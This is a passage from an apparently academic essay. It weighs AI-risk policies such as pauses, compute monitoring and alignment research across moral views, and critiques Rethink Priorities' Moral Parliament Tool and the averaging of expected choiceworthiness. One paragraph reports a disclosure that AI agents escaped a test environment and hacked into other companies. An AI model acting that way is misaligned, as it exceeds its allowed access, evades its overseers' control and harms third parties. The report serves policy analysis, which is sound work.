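On a view built on rights and consent, nobody may impose serious risks or intrusions on people who have not agreed to them, even for a better outcome. On a view built on relationships and self-government, which has something in common with Metz's theory, people must share in the decisions that shape their common life. On a view built on human dignity, it is wrong to treat people as replaceable, because every person has a worth that does not depend on abilities or usefulness. The signs in the table are illustrative, and each intervention appears in two designs.

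| Intervention and design | Rights and consent | Relationships and self-government | Human dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt that legislatures approve, with review dates and room for medical AI | **+** stops companies gambling with everyone's life | **+** a common decision that voters can reverse | **+** protects people without neglecting the sick |
| Open-ended halt that a few powerful states impose | **?** ends the gamble by coercion | **−** most countries have no say | **?** patients bear the cost indefinitely |
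| Monitoring of large data centres, under courts and legislatures | **+** inspects the firms that create the risk | **+** voters can change the rules | **+** protects lives with little intrusion |
| Monitoring of everyone's computer use | **−** intrudes on people who have done nothing | **−** officials can watch their opponents | **−** treats everybody as a suspect |
| Alignment research, with public control over what companies build | **+** reduces a danger without creating another | **+** the public helps choose the goals | **+** keeps machines in the service of people |
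| Alignment research that companies use to justify building sooner | **−** imposes a risk nobody accepted | **−** owners choose the goals | **?** depends on whether people remain in charge |

The first halt gets a plus on the rights view because that view requires consent from the people put at risk. The person-affecting view also concerns people alive now, but it leaves consent out. Someone who considers only life expectancy could accept even the 97% risk of extinction that Bostrom's simplest model allows. On the rights view, a company may not take that gamble for people who have not agreed to it, just as a surgeon may not perform a risky operation on an unwilling patient even if the odds favour it.

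Consent cannot mean that each person has a veto, because some of the dying would accept the risk, others would refuse it, and no policy can satisfy both. Most defenders of rights would settle this by distinguishing between endangering people and failing to rescue them. A company that launches a dangerous system endangers people, while a government that delays it leaves the sick with an illness they already had. A critic who thinks that an avoidable death is equally bad either way will reject the distinction and weigh the deaths from delay against the deaths from launch.

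Even with these new pluses, a long halt fails the strict rule, but it can pass if an intervention only has to be good on most views. A halt that legislatures approve goes from a plus on one of three views to a plus on four of six, so adding non-consequentialist views changes the verdict. Exempting medical AI would also shrink the original minus, since patients would lose less.

How the missing views change the verdict on alignment research depends mostly on what companies do with the results. Suppose a superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and there is a one-in-four chance that governments let a company build it. The overall risk is 5%. If researchers cut the 20% to 10%, and this reassures governments enough that they are certain to allow it, the overall risk rises to 10%. A total utilitarian would then also go from favoring the research to opposing it, so the problem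 is clear even without the missing views. Consent is a further concern, because even a much safer system would impose some risk on people whom nobody had asked.

Whose goals an AI pursues matters most for self-government. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed five executives would be aligned in the narrow sense, but it could end democracy. Longtermists recognise this danger, and MacAskill lists reducing the concentration of human power among the promising ways to improve the future.

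Machines might also have rights. The Forethought series raises the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, even if the being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, alignment research that produced contented servants would wrong them. But giving digital beings full voting rights could also be a mistake, because they could multiply until they outvoted humans, which would be a disaster for anyone who cares about human self-government. The Vatican's 2025 note bases dignity on creation in God's image and doesn't support treating machines as having human dignity, so alignment still gets a plus on that view.

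### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

The case for much wider surveillance comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019). Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly gets devastated by default, meaning while the world stays in its present condition. In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing highly illegal things, states cannot reliably solve the gravest coordination problems, and people have many different motives. If an easily made weapon could destroy a city, someone would eventually use it. To stabilise such a world against dangers of every kind, governments would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

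In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom says his argument gives a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Cremer and Kemp overstate this when they describe him as arguing for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance, but they are right that the weighing depends on the moral view. For a total utilitarian, even a modest reduction in the risk to a vast future could outweigh the lost privacy of eight billion people. On the rights view, a person who has done nothing suspicious has a claim against being constantly watched, and a large benefit to others does not by itself remove that claim.

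The two views are closer on the danger of tyranny. Officials who could watch everyone could identify and defeat their opponents, so voters might never be able to end the scheme. That would destroy self-government, and a permanent tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own definition, because it would lock in a deeply flawed future.

Effective altruists have also objected to the surveillance argument. In *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it is unclear whether we must assume that technology will keep developing. Both objections are factual, and the one about motives is weaker for AI, since a developer could cause a disaster by accident.

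Monitoring the computing power behind the most capable models requires much less surveillance than Bostrom's general solution. Training them takes very large data centres, which few organisations can afford. Inspectors can count chips and check what large clusters are used for without reading private messages. Companies that run nuclear plants or chemical works already accept inspection as a condition of operating. On the rights view, it matters that the inspected firms are the ones creating the danger.

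The narrow design could widen. If better methods allowed a small cluster to train a dangerous system, inspectors would have to cover universities, small firms and eventually private homes to give the same protection. A treaty could set a minimum size for the facilities it covers and require a new vote in each legislature to lower it. The design would then keep its advantage on self-government for as long as voters could refuse the change.

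Cremer and Kemp doubt that such limits survive a scare. They call governments' tendency to reach for emergency powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it still broadly underpins American surveillance. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. But poor preparation could explain both the greater use of emergency powers and the higher death toll. The examples of lasting powers are more relevant to monitoring than this study, and a fear of extinction would be a stronger justification for such powers than terrorism was.

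### Research or delay

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field prefers research to delay. They observe that Ord names AI as the largest contributor to existential risk this century but recommends research into aligned AI, without calling for moratoria, citizen surveys or transparency measures. *Future Proof*, a report for British policymakers, made the same recommendation. Many writers in the field treated an outright halt as infeasible and favoured differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp trace this position to a belief that technology advances whatever anyone decides, or to a wish to see it advance. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon. A 1976 convention banned its military use, and further research seems to have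 dwindled.

Since then, prominent people have publicly asked for delay. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute organised a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Cremer and Kemp had listed the institute among the field's well-funded bodies, and it was now campaigning for a ban. Hardin (2026) reproduces the full text for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

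The signatories were far more varied than the people in surveys of effective altruists. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes their stated concerns, which include extinction and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control.

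Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the signatories would still want public buy-in first. A total utilitarian could support that condition as a useful precaution, but on views built on consent or self-government it matters for its own sake. The institute released an American poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The reported figures do not show this, because a person can reject unregulated development and still favour fast, regulated development.

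Employees of the AI companies followed in July 2026 with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026).

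The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want a pause. They were also a small minority of staff, making up 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a count based on LinkedIn headcounts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Senior people were heavily represented, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that by September the two companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents involving their models, but both were also said to be working on more powerful ones.

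The complaint therefore no longer describes what people in AI safety recommend. Its diagnosis, that moral views were missing, was doubtful even earlier, since total utilitarianism supports delay whenever delay lowers existential risk, and the person-affecting view has more trouble justifying delay. The belief that nobody could stop AI development explains the old preference for research better than any missing moral view does. The letter fits this explanation, because its signatories ask for tools that would make a slowdown possible and cite competition between companies and countries as their reason for saying nothing about slowing down now. This evidence is only suggestive, because the signatories are company employees, not the scholars whom Cremer and Kemp criticised.

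The complaint is partly right when the choice is between building superintelligence later and never building it. Under Bostrom's typology, a permanent halt to technological progress is an existential catastrophe, so someone who accepts the typology can support a pause of decades but has a strong reason to oppose a permanent one. The 2026 letter presents the option to buy time as a way "to realize AI's potential". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that this phrase implies AI is a grand good thing that needs only a little extra care. Cremer and Kemp object similarly to the word "potential" in Ord's definition.

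Some people want to consider never building superintelligence. Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral, completely unnecessary and dangerous, but he supported AI tools that help cure diseases. If immorality is a separate objection for him, proof of safety would not remove it. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the 2026 letter, wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Both the Statement and the letter leave room for these positions, but neither asks for a permanent ban. With a list of views that omits Moore's, people could look for the best time to build superintelligence without asking whether anyone should build it.

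## How non-consequentialist views are turned into scores, and what is lost

A view like Moore's can be on the list and still lose its point when someone converts it into a number. A test that only counts pluses and minuses doesn't need these numbers, but a weighted average requires a figure for how strongly each view favours each option. The Moral Parliament Tool, Rethink Priorities' free software for morally uncertain donors, produces such figures. Shiller (2024) announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*, and the organisation has since adapted it to other problems, such as dividing a health budget. The designers explain their method publicly, so anyone can follow how a moral view becomes a score.

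### From a moral view to a number

The tool describes each moral view, which the designers call a worldview, by five components.

| Component | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | which creatures count: humans, mammals and birds, fish, invertebrates |
| Population | whether they are alive now, will exist soon, or will exist in the future |
| Effect type | creating good things or preventing bad ones |
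| Value type | pleasure and pain, flourishing, justice and equity |
| Risk | how far to avoid bad outcomes or accept gambles |

Within each component, the view gives every item a weight from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). A consequentialist who thinks only pleasure and pain matter gives them a 1 and flourishing a 0. A welfarist consequentialist gives flourishing the same weight as pleasure and pain, but gives animals much lower weights than humans because she presumes they cannot flourish in the relevant sense.

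The tool also contains 19 hypothetical projects, each with a profile showing what share of its benefits goes to each item, for example 90% to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. The tool multiplies each share by the view's weight for that item and adds the results within the component. If a view gives humans a weight of 1 and birds and mammals 0.5, this project gets 0.95 for beneficiaries. The tool then multiplies the components together, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. For risk, the tool instead uses each project's chances of doing nothing, doing better than expected and backfiring, and a risk-averse view puts extra weight on the bad results.

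Finally, the tool multiplies the result by the project's scale, meaning the value a successful project would probably create for someone who cared fully about everything it did. The scale of the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that warns the public about existential threats to get safety laws passed, is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. The designers acknowledge that such figures are uncertain, since they depend on how long and how happy the future will be, and on how much credit one project deserves for saving it. They say they chose default scales that gave intuitive rankings of the projects under each view. That check is sensible for a view the designers hold themselves, but weaker for one they know mainly from books.

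Increasing a project's scale can make up for almost any low score except a true zero. Under one consequentialist view in Rethink Priorities' tool, a project called Lawyers for Chickens scores 137.42, the Tuberculosis Initiative 53.81 and Artists without Borders 0.00. Yet by raising the scale of Artists without Borders far enough, the designers could make what they call "our token humanistic project" the top-scoring project under every view except negative utilitarianism.

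The tool's designers chose positions "about which many in the EA [effective altruism] community might be uncertain", which supports the critics' point that the list comes from one community. The rule is reasonable for a donor in that community, because a view she gives no credence should not change what she does. It becomes a problem when someone cites the tool's output as evidence that a policy looks good across moral views in general, because the tool covers only views that effective altruists take seriously.

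### A Kantian who is indifferent to extinction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant held that all rational agents must follow the supreme principle of morality, whatever they want. A Kantian therefore asks whether an act is permissible before asking how much good it does.

In the tool, the Kantian gives humans full weight and other animals none, because her rules require respect for the rights of rational creatures. She cares only about justice and equity, not pleasure or pain. Her duties not to harm are much stronger than her duties to help, so the designers make her care much more about preventing bad outcomes than about creating good ones, and make her highly risk-averse. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, a later paper for *Bioethics*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues suggest that a Kantian could also give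 weight only to people who already exist.

Each setting comes recognisably from Kant, though some modern Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue that people have duties to animals too. The larger problem is that two of the settings replace a claim about acts with a claim about outcomes. A woman who refuses to poison a well is obeying her duty not to harm. If she pays to clean a well that someone else poisoned, she is helping, which Kant treats as a different and looser kind of duty. The tool counts the clean-up as preventing something bad, which has a high weight in the Kantian settings, so it scores her charity as if it were the duty not to harm.

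A score adjusted for risk aversion also leaves out whose lives or money are at stake. A donor who puts her own money into a long-shot vaccine may waste it, but she wrongs nobody. A company that stakes other people's lives on a new technology may wrong them even if the gamble succeeds. Risk aversion still counts against the donor's gamble, because its results vary so much.

Suppose a donor is choosing between a project that lowers the risk of extinction from AI and a legal-aid charity. The illustrative figures below follow the tool's method but leave out risk. They assume that whoever wrote the extinction project's profile listed happiness and flourishing among its benefits but no gain in justice.

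| Kantian's result for each component | Extinction project | Legal aid |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | 1 (all human) | 1 (all human) |
| Population | 0.1 (a tenth of the benefits go to people alive now) | 1 (all go to people alive now) |
| Effect type | 1 (prevents something bad) | 1 (prevents something bad) |
| Value type | 0 (no gain in justice) | 0.8 (mostly justice) |
| Scale | 10,000 | 10 |
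| **Score** | **0** | **8** |

A consequentialist who gave every item full weight would score the projects 10,000 and 10. This Kantian would give all her money to legal aid and be indifferent to whether an AI killed everyone.

A Kantian can object, on grounds of rights and consent, that developers may not gamble with the lives of people who have not agreed to the risk. That is a strong reason to stop the developers, but the scoring format left it out, because the Kantian profile recorded what would be lost in extinction and not what the developers were doing to people.

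The zero also makes her look like an exception to the broad agreement that preventing an AI massacre would be good. Under the strict rule, her score would block the project to prevent extinction. Effective altruists favour that cause, so a critic cannot assume that misrepresenting a view always helps the people who scored it.

A user who notices the zero can fix it in at least two ways. She can raise the Kantian's weights for pleasure and flourishing from 0 to 0.5, or she can rewrite the profile so that half of the project's benefits count as justice. Either change raises the score from 0 to 500, but the first turns the Kantian into a mild welfarist, and the two can give different scores when the case changes. If everyone exposed to the risk had knowingly agreed to it, there would be much less injustice to prevent. The share of benefits counted as justice should then drop towards zero, and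 the score with it, while the score from the changed weights would stay at 500.

Even the better repair treats justice as a quantity to increase. Suppose campaigners could stop a launch that threatened a million people by secretly releasing a dangerous system in a town of 10,000 and provoking outrage. Counting the people wronged strongly favors the plan. A Kantian would condemn it because it uses the townspeople merely as a means, and would not accept the number of people protected elsewhere as a justification. A format that scores only how much justice a project produces cannot record that objection.

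### What people use when they judge an act

With some effort, a user can fit the Kantian's complaint about consent under "justice and equity", but other moral considerations have no heading in the tool. A study by Clearer Thinking, which makes free tools that help people examine their own judgement, gives some idea of which ones.

Over and Greenberg (2025), in *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, started from 38 principles that might explain why someone would call an act wrong, and wrote 323 short scenarios. In one, a car kills someone's dog, and the owner cooks and eats it. Two AI models rated how badly each scenario breached each principle, and a human settled any clear disagreements. A team then checked the ratings and found that only those for impurity needed changing. Each of 359 participants in the United States judged about 130 scenarios on a scale from 0 (not at all immoral)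 to 5 (extremely immoral). A statistical model then estimated how much weight each principle carried in each person's judgments.

Over and Greenberg dropped the principles that were vague or added little to the predictions, and kept 15. The table sorts these by the tool's value types, though some could fit under a different type. A contractualist, for example, might put the social contract under justice.

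| Value type in the Moral Parliament Tool | Dimensions in the Clearer Thinking study |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | emotional pain, harm to the vulnerable, utilitarianism |
| Flourishing | none that clearly fits |
| Justice and equity | unfairness, inequality, prejudice, abuse of power, property rights |
| No matching type | dishonesty, loyalty, authority, impurity, social taboos, social contract, Christianity |

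Dishonesty, which has no matching type, helped to predict the judgements of 86% of participants, more than any other dimension. Utilitarianism, which in this study means weighing whether an act does more harm than good overall, added little to the predictions for many participants. They may still care about consequences, because the dimensions overlap and their concern for outcomes may be counted under emotional pain instead.

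Secular consequentialists probably find impurity the strangest dimension, and people are divided over it. In Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data*, the 45 participants for whom both impurity and social taboos carried weight gave the owner who ate the dog an average of 4.2 out of 5, while the 15 for whom neither did gave an average of 1.5. Christians tended to put more weight on impurity than other participants did (a correlation of 0.26) and less on utilitarianism (−0.17). Both correlations are modest, and Over warns that findings like these are more likely to be false positives.

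The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's better-known moral foundations theory includes loyalty, authority and sanctity as well as care, fairness and liberty. Some critics inside effective altruism argue that the movement recognises little besides well-being. They say effective altruists treat loyalty or cleanliness as useful habits that prevent quarrels or disease, while much of the world sees them as part of morality itself. Others in the movement reply that they know Haidt's work well and find most values unrelated to welfare unconvincing. Another reason few would miss loyalty, authority and sanctity is that they went with conservative politics in Over's data, and surveys of the community find almost no conservatives.

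The study is weaker evidence against the tool than it may appear from the table. Participants judged what individuals did, whereas the tool divides money among charities. A person can despise lying and see no reason to fund a campaign for honesty. Over and Greenberg don't claim that the ratings track moral truth, and feelings of impurity have often supported contempt for people who did no harm. The study also has no dimension for any religion other than Christianity, because the researchers did not expect enough participants from other faiths.

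The missing dimensions matter more when people use a tool like this for AI policy instead of charity. Whether a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners in a race to build AI is partly a question of loyalty. Whether an international inspectorate may give orders to a national laboratory is partly a question of legitimate authority. A person may also think that creating a mind meant to surpass humanity degrades human beings, even if it makes them richer. She could give "degradation" a weight of 1, but someone would then have to express avoiding degradation as a share of the project's benefits, which it may not be.

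### What the designers can say in reply

Users can change any weight, profile or scale on the tool's website, and with a spreadsheet they can add views and replace the components. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* uses components such as the age of beneficiaries, saving lives versus improving them, and autonomy versus well-being. It adds views including a Libertarian view, that people should make their own healthcare decisions, and the view that we should make up for past injustice.

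A longer list can still have the same kind of gap. One of the health projects teaches married women about family planning services. Official Catholic teaching forbids artificial contraception, so a devout Catholic might object to the project however much it did for women's health and freedom. None of the six views in the healthcare version is religious, and none of its six components accounts for that objection. A user could add a component that did, but only if she knew it was missing.

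In the post that introduced the tool, the designers also concede that deontologists might care more about whether an act is permissible than about its value, might order their preferences differently, and might behave unlike consequentialists in a parliament. They describe the tool's main purpose as teaching. After many hours of discussion, they still found it hard to agree on the settings because several versions of the same view seemed plausible. Clatterbuck and colleagues go further and write that absolute prohibitions "shouldn't be modeled as simple utility subtractions". They hope that the philosopher Seth Lazar's work on deontological decision-making can supply a better approach.

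Their remaining defence is that nobody can compare views without some common format. MacAskill and his co-authors face the same difficulty, because expected choiceworthiness requires strengths of preference that can be compared across theories. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that such comparisons are plausible between similar theories. Many philosophers doubt they are possible between theories that support their verdicts in very different ways. But if a critic rejects every common format, the donor has several theories and no way to choose among projects. She would probably fall back on the theories that do produce numbers, which are mostly consequentialist.

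This defence succeeds against critics who object to any format, but it does not show that the format has to be a number. The strict robustness test needs only a verdict from each view, and a Kantian can say "forbidden" without saying how strongly. Some voting rules need only a ranking. The more information a rule for combining views requires, the more a non-consequentialist has to invent, and averaging requires the most.

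Asking the people who hold a view may also produce better numbers. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which researchers inferred models from participants' choices between cases. Participants preferred these to models they had specified themselves, and the inferred models better predicted their later choices. Researchers could ask practising Kantians or Catholics to choose between pairs of AI policies, then infer the weights from their choices. The method would still assume that their judgements behave like a weighted sum. In the Clearer Thinking study, 15 weights accounted for a little under half of the variation in the typical participant's ratings. Some of the rest must be noise or inconsistency, but some could come from rules that a weighted sum can't capture.

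### A constraint as a veto

The healthcare version shows how the tool currently handles a constraint. One of its COVID projects enforces mask mandates and another encourages vaccination. On the autonomy versus well-being component, the Libertarian gives autonomy a weight of 1 and well-being a weight of 0.2. The mandate project's profile is −0.2 for autonomy, because mandates reduce it, and 1.2 for well-being. The vaccination project's profile is 0.2 for autonomy and 0.8 for well-being.

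- Mask mandate: 1 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.04
- Vaccine outreach: 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36

For the Libertarian, outreach scores nine times as high as the mandate, which sounds right. But on this component the mandate still scores slightly above zero, and at ten times the scale it would score 0.40 and overtake outreach. The tool therefore lets a large enough benefit outweigh coercion. A libertarian who thinks the state has no right to compel people would say that a larger health benefit does not give it that right.

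If someone believes in absolute prohibitions, treating her objection as a veto would be more faithful to her view than scoring it. The tool would first remove the options her view forbids and then score only those that remain, which is close to how she reasons.

It would misrepresent the many other defenders of rights who accept that a right can give way when enough is at stake. Most of them would let a rescuer break into an empty cabin to save a stranded hiker. To describe their view, the tool would need a threshold for how large the benefit must be, and somebody would have to choose that number too.

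Uncertainty makes absolute vetoes harder to use. Almost any policy has some chance of violating someone's rights, so a veto on every such chance would forbid almost every policy. If the tool ignores chances below 1%, it would still veto an inspection programme with a 5% chance of leading officials to read private messages. But the programme's designers could split it into ten smaller programmes, each with an independent chance of 0.5%, and all ten would pass, although together they carry almost the same risk.

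Vetoes also give great power to views that hardly anyone holds. The guide to the tool's methods describes a related rule, maximin, which judges each option by the lowest score that any view gives it. This protects against acts that are horrifying on some view. But under this rule, someone with a tiny credence that felling a tree is as bad as killing many people could never clear a forest. Giving every view on the list a veto would have the same effect, and would reward whoever stated a view in the most absolute terms.

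A veto on government action also covers only what the government itself does. A government that may not coerce anyone cannot enforce a halt or inspect a data centre. If a company then risks everyone's lives, the government has violated no veto. A list of such vetoes would thus tend to favour doing nothing, even when the people whose rights they protect would be safer if the government acted.

A veto would not have helped the Kantian in the worked example either, because she objected to the company's launch and the donor's list contained only projects to fund. A veto can forbid an option on the list, but it cannot strengthen the case for another. Her objection would have counted only if the list had included allowing the launch, or if the project's profile had recorded the wrong it would prevent.

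A compromise would give a veto only to views above some minimum credence, say 10%, and show each view's verdict ("required", "permitted" or "forbidden") beside its score. Views with very low credence, like the tree-lover's, could then no longer decide the outcome, and readers could see objections that don't show up in the score. But a view with a credence of 11% could block a policy, while one with 9% could only lower the policy's average score.

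## How weights and stakes let one view dominate

A weighted average needs no cut-off, because every view on the list counts in proportion to its credence. But the average also reflects how much is at stake according to each view. If far more is at stake on one view than on the others, that view can determine the decision even for someone who thinks it is almost certainly false.

### The arithmetic of averaging

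To find the expected choiceworthiness (*EC*) of an option *A*, a person multiplies her credence in each theory by the strength of the reasons that theory gives for *A*, then adds up the results:

*EC*(*A*) = *C*₁ × *CW*₁(*A*) + *C*₂ × *CW*₂(*A*) + … + *C*ₙ × *CW*ₙ(*A*)

Here *C*₁ is her credence in theory 1, and *CW*₁(*A*) is how choiceworthy option *A* is according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend choosing the option with the highest total whenever the theories' strengths are comparable.

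People weigh stakes against probability when they are unsure of the facts. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, give the example of locking a bicycle outside the office. The chance of theft on any given day is probably under 5%, but losing the bicycle would be much worse than having to turn a key. MacAskill and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to morality. Suppose someone could seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly greater harm. She has a credence of 51% in a theory on which refusing would be slightly wrong, and 49% in one on which going ahead would be gravely wrong. They think going ahead would be reckless.

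The stakes differ far more when a decision affects the long-run future. Suppose eight billion people are alive now and 10^16 could live in the future, a tenth of Riedener's figure for a billion years on Earth. A person must secure either all the future lives or all the present ones. Her credence is *p* in total utilitarianism and 1 − *p* in a view that counts only present people, and both views give the same value to each life they count.

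- Securing the future: *p* × 10^16
- Securing the present: *p* × 8 × 10^9 + (1 − *p*) × 8 × 10^9 = 8 × 10^9

Securing the future scores higher than saving everyone alive whenever *p*, the credence in total utilitarianism, is above 8 × 10^9 ÷ 10^16, which is 8 in 10 million. Someone with a credence of one in a million would therefore have to sacrifice everyone alive for the sake of future people who, she is almost certain, do not count.

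Nobody faces a choice that stark, but Greaves and Ord reach a similar result with a milder one. They assume that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If future people count, the expected gain is 700 million lives and the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. Total utilitarianism therefore favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, and a credence of about 1% in total utilitarianism is enough to justify it. If 10^16 people could live in the future and eight billion are alive now, a credence of 8 in 100,000 is enough.

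Greaves and Ord also consider a case in which settling 100,000 planets would lower everyone's quality of life by a tenth for a century. They assume that life on those planets would be only half as good as on Earth, but the ratio still rises to 100 million to one.

They call this overpowering and show that it does not depend on their particular figures. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, and on some other views each extra person adds less value than the one before. On these views and on person-affecting views, the amount at stake stops growing or approaches a limit as the future population increases, while on total utilitarianism it keeps growing. So for any credence in total utilitarianism above zero, some population is large enough for that view to prevail.

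The result concerns only which outcomes are better. A person who accepts it can still refuse to violate someone's rights to bring about the better outcome, if she keeps her moral constraints outside the average.

Greaves and Ord admit that some readers will take the result as proof that averaging is a bad rule. A minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is extremely good should not lead anyone to do it. They also discuss Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises an arbitrarily large reward in exchange for a wallet. If maximizing expected value means handing it over, the rule has gone wrong at the extremes. But people sensibly insure their houses against unlikely fires, so Greaves and Ord would repair the rule for tiny probabilities and enormous stakes and keep it elsewhere.

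They compare the extinction case to insurance, because they think an honest inquirer should give total utilitarianism or its close relatives a probability of at least about 1%. Every known way of ranking populations has some implication that most people find hard to accept, so nobody is in a position to dismiss this one. That reply is stronger for the extinction example, which requires a probability of about 1%, than for a choice in which 8 in 10 million would be enough. They do not argue against readers who reject averaging altogether.

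### When a longer list changes the decision

If the person with a 10% credence in total utilitarianism learns of five neglected views and cuts that credence to 2%, she should still accept the sacrifice in Greaves and Ord's extinction example, as long as the stakes on the new views are limited. The critics would have improved her list of views without changing her choice.

Some views that look like rivals to total utilitarianism may support much the same decisions. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, by Tarsney and Thomas (2024), shows that this can happen when the background population, meaning the people a choice does not affect, is large enough. Average utilitarianism then ranks options almost as a critical-level view does, on which an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above a fixed level. For example, if a trillion unaffected people have an average well-being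 of 50, adding a million people at 60 raises the average by about 0.00001, and adding two million raises it by about twice as much. The value of adding people therefore grows with their number, as it does under total utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter.

Including a missing view can change the decision if its stakes also grow with the population and it favours the opposite choice. A critical-level view with a high threshold meets both conditions if most future lives would fall below that threshold. Greaves and Ord show that 40% credence in total utilitarianism and 10% in a critical-level view is equivalent to 50% credence in a single critical-level view with a fifth of the original threshold. A large population of mediocre lives can then count as an enormous loss.

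Suffering-focused views can have the same effect, though Greaves and Ord do not include them. Suppose each future life contains 10 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Total utilitarianism values it at 9. A view that gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness, a ratio Gloor mentions, values it at 10 − 100, or −90. If credence in this view is just over a tenth of the credence in total utilitarianism, the weighted average counts against a larger future. So a critic who wants to change the decision would do better to argue for a view like this, which many effective altruists already discuss, than to add several person-affecting ones.

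One view's dominance matters only where the views disagree. Nearly every view favours preventing an AI massacre, so the weights given to the views affect how much to spend on prevention, but not whether it is worthwhile. The weights matter more for a long halt to AI development, or for a gamble that risks extinction for a chance at a much better future.

### The missing common scale

The calculation about suffering assumed that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views. If a unit of suffering is worth the same instead, happiness counts for a hundredth of its former value on the suffering-focused view, and each life is worth −0.9. The suffering-focused view would then need ten times the credence of total utilitarianism to outweigh it, rather than a tenth. Neither view determines which comparison is right.

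Greaves and Ord give a simpler case. One population has four people with a well-being of 50 each, and another has sixteen people with 25 each. The larger population's total is 200 units higher, but its average is 25 lower. With equal credence in the total and average views, the larger population comes out better. Multiplying the average view's numbers by a million makes the smaller one come out better, although the average view still ranks every pair of populations the same way.

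One way to set a common scale for two moral views is to start from cases where they agree. For example, total utilitarianism and a person-affecting view can agree on the value of curing someone who already exists. Greaves and Ord stay neutral between this method and its rivals, but their figure of 1% depends on it, as does the figure of 8 in 10 million. Such an overlap is harder to find between total utilitarianism and a theory of rights.

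Some moral theories rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another. MacAskill and his co-authors think Kant's theory is probably one of these, ranking murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help. Someone with any credence in such a theory cannot average over all her theories, so she needs a different decision rule. Adding one Kantian view can therefore change her decision even though it brings no large stakes.

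### Limiting the effect of stakes

MacAskill and his co-authors recommend different rules for different kinds of theory. They use variance voting for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but share no common scale. The person rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, or spread, and then averages them, weighted by credence in each theory. This prevents a theory from gaining influence simply because its numbers are large.

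In the illustration below, a donor has a credence of 0.4 in total utilitarianism and 0.6 in a view that counts only present people.

| Option | Total utilitarianism | Present people only |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 100 | 0 |
| New clinics | 10 | 10 |
| Closing existing clinics | −90 | −90 |

Averaging the raw scores gives safety research 40 and new clinics 10. If the donor is choosing only between these two, variance voting rescales each view's scores to +1 and −1. The averages are then −0.2 for safety research and 0.2 for new clinics, so new clinics win. With only two options, total utilitarianism prevails only if the donor's credence in it is above one half, however many future people there may be.

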